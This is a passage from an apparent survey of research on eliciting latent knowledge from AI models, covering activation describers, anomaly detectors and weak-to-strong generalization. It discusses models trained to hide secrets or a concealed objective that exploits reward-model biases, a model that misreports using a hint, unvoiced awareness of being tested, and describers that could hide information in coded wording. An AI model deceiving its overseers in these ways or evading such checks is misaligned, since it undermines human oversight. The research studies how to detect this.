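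For this to work, researchers must be able to find the reasons and tell normal ones from abnormal ones. ARC regards finding explanations as a fairly modest goal for interpretability, so the whole field would face a serious obstacle if it proved infeasible. ARC also thinks that a formal definition of "explanation" would make finding explanations a well-defined search problem, and that there is a plausible argument that the search is feasible. It treats telling different mechanisms apart as a separate problem. ARC has offered prizes for algorithmic questions from its research, and closed a contest on two matrix problems after receiving useful entries but no complete solution.

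Mallen and colleagues tested a statistical version that doesn't need a definition of a reason. They recorded the outputs of the probes on every layer for each of Alice's easy questions to learn which combinations were normal, then measured how far the outputs for each new question departed from those combinations. The detector was given no examples of Bob, but it distinguished his hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of 0.95 on the same scale as before.

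That score measures only how well the detector ranks questions. Someone still has to decide how unusual a question must be to raise an alarm. Mallen and colleagues warn that this may be difficult when all the trusted examples are easy, since honest answers to hard questions may look unusual too. This could make the detector useless in the vault. The SmartVault is valuable because it finds plans nobody has thought of, and a new way of protecting the diamond would also look unlike the trusted scenes. The detector would have to ignore what is new about the plan and react only if the diamond appears on camera for a new reason.

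## Can a second model be trained to put activations into words?

ELK's reporter is supposed to answer whatever people ask, whereas a probe answers only one question and an anomaly detector only flags anomalies. Since 2024, researchers have built something close to such a reporter for language models. They feed the activations of one language model, the target, into a second, the describer, and train the describer to answer questions about them in ordinary English.

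### Training on questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a describer much as others train models to answer questions about images, using activations paired with questions and correct answers. Nobody can look up what an activation means, so they instructed the target to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and based the answers on that instruction. Another language model wrote the instructions and the questions and answers about them. A typical question is about the assistant's tone. In some examples, the describer received only activations from the user's message and the target's reply, which come after the instruction but still carry information about it.

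Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a describer that could handle questions very unlike those in its training. Their oracle is a copy of the target with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations come from, a row of question marks as placeholders, and the question. At each placeholder, the researchers add one of the target's activation vectors, v, to the oracle's own activation, h:

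h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The added vector is therefore always as long as the one already there, whatever its original length. The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks:

- It answers LatentQA's questions about hidden instructions.
- It answers yes–no questions about a text the target has read, such as whether a movie review is positive or a statement is true.
- It receives activations from a short stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that came before or after.

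The third task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Training takes only about ten hours on one high-end chip for a model with eight billion parameters.

All these tasks have answers that somebody could find in a text, so two strategies fit the training data. A describer could learn to report what the target represents, or it could learn to reconstruct the target's input and answer from that. The second strategy is a version of the human simulator that uses a language model's general knowledge instead of a person's.

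### What a reader of the text could guess

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested which strategy describers use. "Privileged" information is information that people can get only by looking inside the target. They first used a test from earlier work in which the target reads about, say, the United States and the describer has to name the currency. They also gave the same kind of model the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, a describer trained on LatentQA's data and the text-only model both averaged 64% correct across six kinds of question. With Ministral 8B, the describer scored 61% and the text-only model 68%.

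They also trained a separate model to rebuild the text from one layer's activations. Llama answered from the rebuilt text and did at least as well as the describer on four of the six kinds of question. A good score on this test is therefore no evidence of privileged information, though the result doesn't prove that the describer worked the same way.

Li and colleagues tested the describer on facts that only the target had been trained on. They made up people with a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. The describer had to answer questions about these people from the target's activations. In one version, the attributes were typical of people with such names. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used invented names and attributes. The table shows how often each method named the right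 country.

| Biographies | Text-only model | Describer |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes typical for the name | 36% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

The 72% is less impressive in light of the other rows. With the shuffled biographies, the describer's answers matched the original, typical attributes better than the ones the target had learned. For example, if the target had learned that someone with an Italian name came from Japan, the describer would tend to say Italy.

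Li and colleagues then reversed the situation, so that the describer knew about the invented people and the target didn't. A faithful describer would have failed completely. Their describer named the right food 45% of the time and the right country 12% of the time. It may have gotten some of these right by guessing among the few answers it had learned, but those guesses would still have come from the describer rather than the target.

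Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test, since the original data wasn't public. They showed the target only a sentence giving a person's name. Accuracy was about 5% for an untrained model and about 14% for their oracles on three openly available models, while an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. They also questioned how robustly the activations represent the facts, since the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes–no versions.

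That is a reasonable defence of the low scores, and the improvement suggests that the oracles get some information from the target. But an oracle that is wrong six times out of seven is hard to use when nobody knows the answer.

### Secrets that are not in the text

Models trained to keep secrets provide a better test. Karvonen and colleagues used three families of models built by Cywiński and colleagues, whose earlier comparison had favoured methods that see only the model's text. The first family hides a secret word, the second the user's gender, and the third an instruction that it follows, written in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. Cywiński and colleagues first checked that the models really used their secrets. For instance, when asked to give hints about any word it liked, the first kind of model usually chose its secret word. They also mixed a lot of unrelated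 chat into the training for the first two families, because training on a very narrow topic can leave unusually obvious traces in a model's activations.

Karvonen and colleagues asked their oracle a single question about each model's activations. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On the encoded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It also matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three families.

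The secret word is the most convincing case because it appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, and the oracle was a copy of the original model, which had not learned any secret. Each of the 20 models had a different word, so an oracle that always guessed one of those words would have been right 5% of the time. The encoded instruction is weaker evidence because it was in the prompt. Cywiński and colleagues note that the original model could already decode some Base64, so an oracle might have recovered the encoded text and decoded it without learning what the target was doing with it.

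In a fourth test, Karvonen and colleagues used models they had trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and the oracle described the difference. An investigating model that read these descriptions could typically identify the kind of bad advice. It did about as well as it did with an existing interpretability tool, and slightly better than with text-only methods.

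Karvonen and colleagues didn't train the oracle to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little evidence, and its answers give no useful indication of confidence. Results can also depend on details of training. A describer trained only on LatentQA's data got 91% on the gender test with the best learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights) but 65% with the second best. Researchers who already know the secret can see which setting works, but in a real investigation they would have two describers that disagreed and no known answer to check them against.

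These systems remain hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names text reconstruction as one reason, and identifies problems with both LatentQA's data and the task of predicting nearby text. It proposes improvements including better conversations and activations from several layers at once. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that the researchers couldn't reproduce LatentQA from the released code and model. They left it out of their comparison because a broken baseline would have made their own method look good.

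### Learning to predict the target

If labels limit a describer to what people already know, researchers could train it without them. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, from the research organization Transluce, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train mainly on predicting upcoming text. They divide a passage into three stretches of 16 tokens and let the target read the first two. For each token in the second stretch, an encoder reduces the target's activations to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder then predicts the third stretch from those concepts alone.

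The researchers then train the decoder to answer questions, starting with what the target assumes about its user. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. If the decoder gives a surprising answer, people can also look up which concepts were active.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for prime numbers it hadn't memorized, such as the 9,973rd, and included each answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to claim that it had worked out the answer with clever mathematics. Decoders that read its activations revealed the hint far more often. The decoder with no limit on the number of concepts did best, and a LatentQA describer did almost as well.

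So a describer can be more honest than the model it describes. But the hint was in the user's message, and the decoders received the activations from that message, so a describer that only reconstructed the message's text could have passed too.

The decoder's description has better support in another case, where Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked what else the model was considering besides numbers, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90%. A well-informed reader might also guess that 9.11 suggests a date, but an earlier intervention on the target supports the description, since suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error.

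Limiting the number of concepts makes the decoder easier to check but can also block information. On one method of tricking the model into giving dangerous instructions, removing the limit more than tripled how often the decoder detected what was happening. The concepts didn't get much easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens of training.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

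Anthropic's researchers went further and trained a describer without any questions. In the method of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a describer turns an activation h into a text z of fewer than 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version,

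‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The describer earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

This formula doesn't require z to make sense to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries of text written by Claude, and then penalize the describer for moving too far from its starting point. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructor explains about 30–40% of the variation between activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

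Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the meaning and not in a code hidden in the exact wording. But the descriptions often contained false claims about the text the target had read, and further training didn't reduce the rate. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records might name a specific source that the passage never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens.

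Researchers can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself. They can't directly check its claims about what the target was thinking, which are the claims they need the describer for, but some indirect checks are possible. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions that showed a reward for even numbers, and a user asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. This suggests that the description captured something that influenced the model's choice.

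Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations also showed signs that the model thought it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. They appeared in only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

The suspicion could be the describer's rather than the model's, because a reader might recognize a test from the transcript alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because the describer sees only one activation at a time and has little chance to draw further conclusions, though they present this as speculation. When they pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test", the descriptions showed more signs of suspicion, and pushing the other way produced fewer. This shows that the descriptions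 respond to the activations, but not that a given description reports what the model believed.

In their most demanding test, they used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to hide an objective. It had read fabricated documents about a University of Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases. With the describer, agents could succeed without access to the model's training data, which they couldn't reliably do with earlier tools. For example, an agent would get the model to put chocolate in a recipe and find this identified in the description as a known reward-model bias.

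However, the describer started as a copy of the model with the secret, so it had also learned about the fake study. It may have detected chocolate in the activation and filled in the rest from its own training. Investigators who only want to know what the model has learned can still use these descriptions, since the describer's knowledge came from the model. The goal of ELK is to find out what the target represents about the particular input it is processing, and the secret-word test is a better test of that because the oracle had no knowledge of the secret. Still, the activations must affect the descriptions to some extent, because describers trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

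### Does reconstruction rule out the human simulator?

Suppose researchers trained this kind of describer on the SmartVault's predictor. If the describer wrote only what a viewer would conclude, it would say that the diamond was on its pedestal even when the predictor represented a theft. The reconstructor would then rebuild an activation for a safe diamond, and the describer would lose reward for the difference. Unlike training on labels, this method would penalize the error even in the 100 scenes that nobody can label, because it compares the rebuilt activation with the original.

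But the size of the penalty depends on how much of the activation represents the theft. Existing descriptions leave 20–40% of the variation unexplained. If the theft accounted for 0.1%, leaving it out would add almost no penalty, and the describer might score better by using its limited text to describe the lighting.

The describer could also mention the theft in a code that people don't understand. Whenever the diamond is gone, it might write that the pedestal looks slightly cold. The reconstructor could learn what this means, while people reading the description would see no cause for alarm. Paraphrasing or translating the sentence wouldn't reveal the code, because the new wording would still mean that the pedestal looks slightly cold. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes but expect that enough training pressure would eventually produce them.

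Even a faithful description might not answer the owner's question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their describer further on LatentQA's labelled examples so that it could answer particular questions. Slightly rewording a question then changed its scores by up to ten percentage points, and it confidently made things up. They found these made-up answers harder to recognize than fabrications in unprompted descriptions, because a question suggests a plausible answer. Training on labelled questions also brings back the original problem, since a human simulator can fit those labels too.

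### Knowledge that a model isn't ready to say

A describer might do well on some of a model's knowledge and miss the rest. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported such a division inside Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a new technique, the Jacobian lens, to find the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, which they call the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of human consciousness inspired the work, place the J-space within a band of intermediate layers.

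The model can, unsurprisingly, report what is in the J-space, since the lens selects for what it can report. More importantly, the model also uses these representations for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning, and different computations can draw on them. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

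If this holds more generally, a describer may help detect deliberate deception. A model that plans several steps ahead to hide a theft would probably need representations close to words, which a describer has the best chance of finding.

But Anthropic also found that most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. A predictor might represent a theft without making it available for deliberate reasoning, much as a doctor can see that a patient is ill without being able to say why. Such knowledge may still be possible to put into words. A model can state a simple fact that it recalled without the J-space, and a describer might learn to read representations that the target doesn't report. Even so, the result means that success with secrets a model can already express is weak evidence that a describer would succeed with knowledge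 the model can't express.

The J-space also illustrates the problem with reconstruction. Anthropic reports that its patterns influence the model's reasoning even though they are smaller in magnitude than other representations. Reconstruction error is a squared distance, so leaving out a pattern half as large adds about a quarter as much error, however much the pattern affects what the model does next. These findings come from a model that learned to use language. A vault predictor trained only on video has no words it could be ready to say, and it may have nothing like a J-space for a describer to read.

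## Is weak-to-strong generalization the same problem as ELK?

Reporters, probes and describers mostly learn from questions whose answers people know, but we want them to stay truthful on questions that people can't check. Burns and colleagues studied this kind of generalization by using a small language model, instead of a person, to supply the training answers.

### How the experiment works

For each task, they used three models:

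1. The weak supervisor is a small model that learns from correct labels on half of the data. Its predictions for the other half are the "weak labels".
2. The strong student is a much larger model that learns only from the weak labels.
3. The strong ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels. It shows roughly how well the model could do if it used everything it knows.

They then calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

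PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 percentage points and the student has closed 15 of them, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

It isn't obvious that the student should gain anything, since its training rewards it for repeating labels that are wrong 40% of the time. Burns and colleagues were hopeful because a large model has learned a great deal before this training starts. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to indicate which part of the model's knowledge the task calls for, and labels with many mistakes may be enough.

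### Results from 2023

The models came from the GPT-4 family and ranged from GPT-4 itself down to one whose initial training used about a ten-millionth as much computation. The table shows the results when students simply trained on the weak labels.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes–no answers on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science | Above 20% even for very wide gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students |
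| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the gap was small |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The last row is the most worrying, because developers use reward models to train their assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that simply relying on human ratings would probably work poorly for models that know much more than the raters.

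Several changes helped on some tasks. In chess, Burns and colleagues trained a slightly larger model on the weak labels, then used its predictions to train a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This raised PGR in chess, but it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the models to predict the text of the conversations, without showing them which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

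### Letting the student disagree

The biggest improvement came from an extra term in training, the confidence loss. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The full loss for each example is

(1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂).

Here f is the probability the student gives to "true", w is the supervisor's probability, and f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for being far from a target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students.

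This is the same as training the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own rounded guess. Suppose the supervisor assigns a statement a 70% probability of being true and the student assigns it 10%. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 70%. With α at 0.75, the student's guess is rounded to 0, so the target is a quarter of 70%, or 17.5%, and the student's estimate hardly has to change.

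The confidence loss is a regularizer, since it gives some solutions a lower total loss than others that fit the labels just as well or better. It favours confident answers whether or not they are true. This strengthens whatever view the student has formed early in training, which helps if that view is more accurate than the supervisor's. But if the student has started to predict what its supervisor would say, the loss could make it more confident in those predictions. Contrast-consistent search also rewards confidence, and it sometimes found Alice's opinion of a movie review.

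The rounding creates another difficulty. Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that half the examples in each batch counted as true, because their datasets were half true and half false. For other datasets, they say the share counted as true should come from the supervisor's predictions. In the vault, this could build the viewer's mistakes into the training. Suppose 100 of the 700 scenes that an unaided person can judge are obvious thefts. She misses another 300 thefts, so the diamond is gone in 400 scenes, but she labels it gone in only 100. A cut-off based on her labels would round the student's guess to "gone" in 100 scenes, so in at least 300 of the 400 thefts it would push the student towards "still there".

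### How the parts match

| Weak-to-strong experiment | ELK |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | The person who labels the scenes |
| Strong student | The reporter, which can use what the predictor knows |
| Student that copies the supervisor's errors | The human simulator |
| Strong ceiling | Roughly, the direct translator |

Burns and colleagues make the third comparison themselves, citing the human simulator as an important way for their students to fail.

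The last row is less exact, because a direct translator passes on the predictor's mistakes, whereas the ceiling model is trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty (reporting what you believe) from saying what is true, but PGR measures only the second. The difference doesn't matter when the strong model is right, as it is in ELK's standard example.

An advantage of the experiments is that they can measure how much the student copies its supervisor. If a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 questions, a perfect student will agree with it on only those 60. A student that keeps the 60 correct answers and fixes 15 of the 40 errors still shares the other 25, so it agrees with the supervisor on 85. In the experiments, agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some of the errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement,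 mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed with the truth more often than with the supervisor.

Copying also got worse during training. When the gap between the models was wide, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. In real use, nobody could find that peak, because measuring accuracy requires correct labels.

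More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging if it also holds for people's errors, but later theorems and experiments have shown that the result depends heavily on how easy the errors are to copy.

Burns and colleagues also tried reading the answers from the model's internals. A linear probe trained with correct labels on the original model's last layer was right 72% of the time on average, and fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on the weak labels, a probe trained with correct labels reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap. So training on faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to read. The probe was also clearly more accurate than the students trained on weak labels. As with the "quirky" models that give Bob wrong answers, the correct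 answers could still be read from the model's internals. But this probe needed correct labels, which nobody has for the scenes that matter most in ELK.

### Labels with and without mistakes

The direct translator and the human simulator fit ELK's error-free labels equally well, but when a weak supervisor's labels contain mistakes, a model that copies the supervisor fits them better than one that answers correctly. Burns and colleagues expect that plain training on unlimited data would produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

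The students that outperformed their supervisors therefore did so despite a disadvantage that an honest reporter wouldn't have in ELK. This is some reason for optimism, because it shows that training on limited data can favour a natural solution over one that fits better. It doesn't follow that training would favour the translator in ELK, where another reporter fits the data equally well. The students may have done well only because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large one to learn, and a person's mistakes could be much easier to learn.

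### From easy questions to hard ones

Christiano and colleagues start from a strategy closer to what researchers call easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model trains on correct labels for easy questions and then has to answer hard ones. At first sight, they thought it might well work, because the most natural way to answer may be to put the predictor's understanding of a scene into words.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that this can work surprisingly well. They gave language models easy questions with answers, such as high-school science problems, and tested them on hard ones, such as college problems. Their score resembles PGR but starts from what the strong model can do without any labels:

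(trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained).

The scores were usually between 70% and 100%, even when the models saw only about ten easy examples. The score fell as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples gave 74% and third-grade examples gave 57%. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by getting it to answer from some general representation of truth.

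The choice of starting point matters for PGR too. Suppose the large model in the earlier example is right 72% of the time with no training on the task. The student's 75% still gives a PGR of 50%, but measured from 72%, the student has gained only 3 of a possible 18 points, or 17%. In chess, Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model with no training on the puzzles. A student can therefore beat its supervisor even when training on the supervisor's labels has made it worse at the task.

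Burns and colleagues got mixed results in their easy-to-hard tests. Models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on average, but they did no better than untrained models, or slightly worse, on puzzles that are hard for people. Preliminary results were very good on the language tasks, where GPT-4 estimated the difficulty of each question.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned to write solutions to maths problems lost accuracy when they moved from easy problems to hard ones. Models that score solutions could generalize from easy problems to hard ones, according to a later summary in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). This difference may favour ELK, because the reporter only has to answer questions about a plan, not produce one.

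Kordi and colleagues are themselves much less optimistic. They took the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and estimated how hard each question was, in the way that exam boards do for students. In their formula, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

so it has an even chance when the two are equal. They sorted the questions of each benchmark into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Models improved mostly on levels close to the one they had trained on. Further away, the benefit shrank, and accuracy eventually fell below that of the untrained model.

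This seems to contradict Hase and colleagues because the two groups mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that models get wrong. Most models fail the questions at their hardest level, perhaps because they don't know the answers, in which case there is nothing to elicit. In ELK, a hard scene is one that a person can't judge but the predictor understands. Hase and colleagues used measures of difficulty that are closer to this, such as school grade, so their result is probably more relevant. But when fine-tuning on easy questions makes a model worse than it was before, the model has stopped giving some right answers that it used to give, which is the kind of failure that ELK is about.

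Newer tests show that generalization depends on both the type of training and the type of question. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy instances, such as plans with fewer steps, improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain fine-tuning. Applying a procedure learned in one representation to another was harder. This could be a problem for a reporter if the predictor represents hard scenes differently from easy ones.

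The tests by Canavan and colleagues are a more direct warning. One of their methods trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would learn to recognize truth in general. They then used this probe and various other methods to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation or a change of tense reduced accuracy much less. On statements by politicians and other public comments, almost every method tracked political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

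The number-comparison probe did better on the task of telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods, but they point out that these use similar confidence losses. They also warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use.

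### What an average leaves out

PGR can't show whether a method meets ELK's worst-case standard, because PGR is an average over questions, and Burns and colleagues usually then take the median over tasks. A method with a median PGR of 80% can still hurt performance on some datasets, as the confidence loss did.

The vault example shows that PGR measures how many mistakes a reporter makes but not where it makes them. An unaided person is right on 700 of the 1,000 scenes, the simulator of an aided human on 900, and the direct translator on all 1,000. With the person as the supervisor and the translator as the ceiling, the simulator's PGR is 200 out of 300, or 67%, which is higher than most students in the 2023 experiments achieved with plain training. But the simulator is wrong in exactly the 100 scenes where nobody can find the theft. A noisy direct translator that made 100 mistakes at random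 would have the same PGR, although its mistakes would be far easier to catch by training several reporters and comparing them.

Burns and colleagues don't claim that a high PGR would be enough. They list as an open question whether a reward model trained this way would hold up when another model optimizes against it, as the SmartVault would. They also say that trusting such methods in high-stakes settings will require understanding when and why they work, as well as strong benchmark results.

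Their goal is also more limited than ELK's. They want to align the first model that can do alignment research and have it work out how to align its successors. They assume, among other things, that the model isn't deceptive before they start and that it may be only moderately superhuman. The gap they need to bridge might then be equivalent to, say, 10,000 times as much computation, which is well within the range they tested. They also assume that the concept they want to elicit, such as honesty, is natural to the model. They don't take these assumptions for granted and want researchers to test them.

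Elicitation depends heavily on how natural the concept is to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model could pick the better of two poems without any labels, when the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun had nothing to do with its concept of a good poem. Weak labels would at least have provided some evidence of the rule. But a concept that the model barely represents will need much better labels than one it uses all the time, and in ELK's counterexamples the predictor may have no simple concept of a diamond.

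### Why people may be worse supervisors than small models

Burns and colleagues name two important differences between their experiments and human supervision of superhuman models, and both could make the results look too good.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" lists imitation saliency as one difference between its experiments and the future problem of people supervising stronger models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. Such a model may work out what a person would say as easily as it works out what is true. Nobody trained GPT-4 to predict the mistakes of a much smaller model, so it probably had no existing representation of them. This could explain why larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and the trend might reverse if the supervisors were people.

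People can also be consistently wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a task on which language models are much better than people. Five annotators gave perfectly consistent labels, but only 60% of their test labels were correct. A check for contradictions would not catch a student that had learned to imitate them. Burns and colleagues suggest testing how much this matters by having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models.

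The other difference is pretraining leakage. The strong models were pretrained on a huge amount of text by people who could do the tasks. Simple science questions from the tests had probably appeared in some form on the internet, and the pretraining data included chess games between strong players. To do well, the models only had to reproduce the kinds of answers in that data. Hase and colleagues have a similar problem, since they couldn't rule out that their models' training data included the test questions.

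A superhuman model may know things that nobody has written down, and these could be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues found that, for the largest models, a prompt with five correctly answered examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning. They suspect that prompting works especially well for tasks a model has effectively seen before, so this result may reflect the tasks more than how easy it is to elicit knowledge in general.

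To avoid leakage, Burns and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with images. The students were built on DINO, a family of vision models that learn from pictures without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. They trained a linear probe on the activations of one DINO model, using AlexNet's answers as labels, and it reached 64.2% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so the PGR was about 42%.

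This is good evidence that weak labels can elicit knowledge a model has never seen anyone express. It is also closer to the vault, where the predictor learns from footage rather than text. But the students had to name ordinary objects in photographs, which people can see too. The test doesn't cover a predictor that understands the world through concepts people don't have. It also doesn't test imitation saliency, because a model trained only on pictures has no particular reason to represent AlexNet's mistakes.

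## When does a strong student stop copying its supervisor's errors?

Training on faulty labels rewards a model for reproducing their errors, yet the strong students in the 2023 experiments reproduced only some of them. Perhaps they could not reproduce the rest. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) formalize this idea as a theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

### Errors the student can't express

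They treat fine-tuning as choosing one function from a fixed set, such as all the linear probes that could sit on a model's last layer. The student picks the function whose outputs come closest to the supervisor's labels, measured by the average squared difference. The theorem needs two assumptions about the set. It must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two functions in the set is also in it, which holds for linear probes. It must also contain a function that gives the right answers. Then

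student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement,

where the disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the supervisor's labels. In other words, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. The supervisor can be wrong in any way at all.

Suppose the right answer to each of four questions is 1, and the supervisor answers 1, 1, 0, 1. Its error is 0.25. The table compares a student that must give every question the same answer with one that can fit any labels.

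| Student | Outputs | Disagreement | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer for all questions | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Any answers | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first student chooses 0.75 because that is the average of the labels. It differs from three labels by 0.25 and from the fourth by 0.75, so its mean squared error against the labels is 0.1875. It can't reproduce the supervisor's mistake, so the mistake slightly shifts its answers to all four questions instead. The second student copies the mistake exactly, so it doesn't improve on the supervisor.

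The proof treats each list of answers as a point in space. The student's point is the point in the allowed set nearest to the supervisor's. The set also contains the truth and, because it is convex, the whole straight line from the student to the truth. If the angle at the student between the truth and the supervisor were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student would not have been at the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them, which is the inequality above.

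The assumption that the set contains the truth matters as much as convexity. If the truth is only close to something in the set, the guarantee weakens by an amount that shrinks as the gap closes. Suppose the right answers are 1, 1, 0, 1 and the supervisor gets them all right. The student that has to give one answer still says 0.75 and disagrees by 0.1875, but now all of that disagreement makes it worse than the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues saw this pattern when they swapped the roles of their weak and strong models. They also found that the larger model isn't always the stronger one. When data for the initial training was scarce, a two-layer network learned better representations than an eight-layer one, and the two swapped roles as weak and strong.

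On artificial data, the gain matched the disagreement almost exactly. Charikar and colleagues also trained students to predict properties of molecules, and used the theorem to choose the supervisor, out of eight, whose error minus the disagreement was smallest. This found the best student on two of three datasets. On one of those two, the predicted upper limit on the student's squared error was −0.89. A squared error can't be negative, so the terms that the simple version of the theorem leaves out can't have been small. The method also needs correct labels to calculate the supervisor's error.

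*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. It also covers non-convex sets by mixing the outputs of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

### The guarantee disappears when the student can simulate a human

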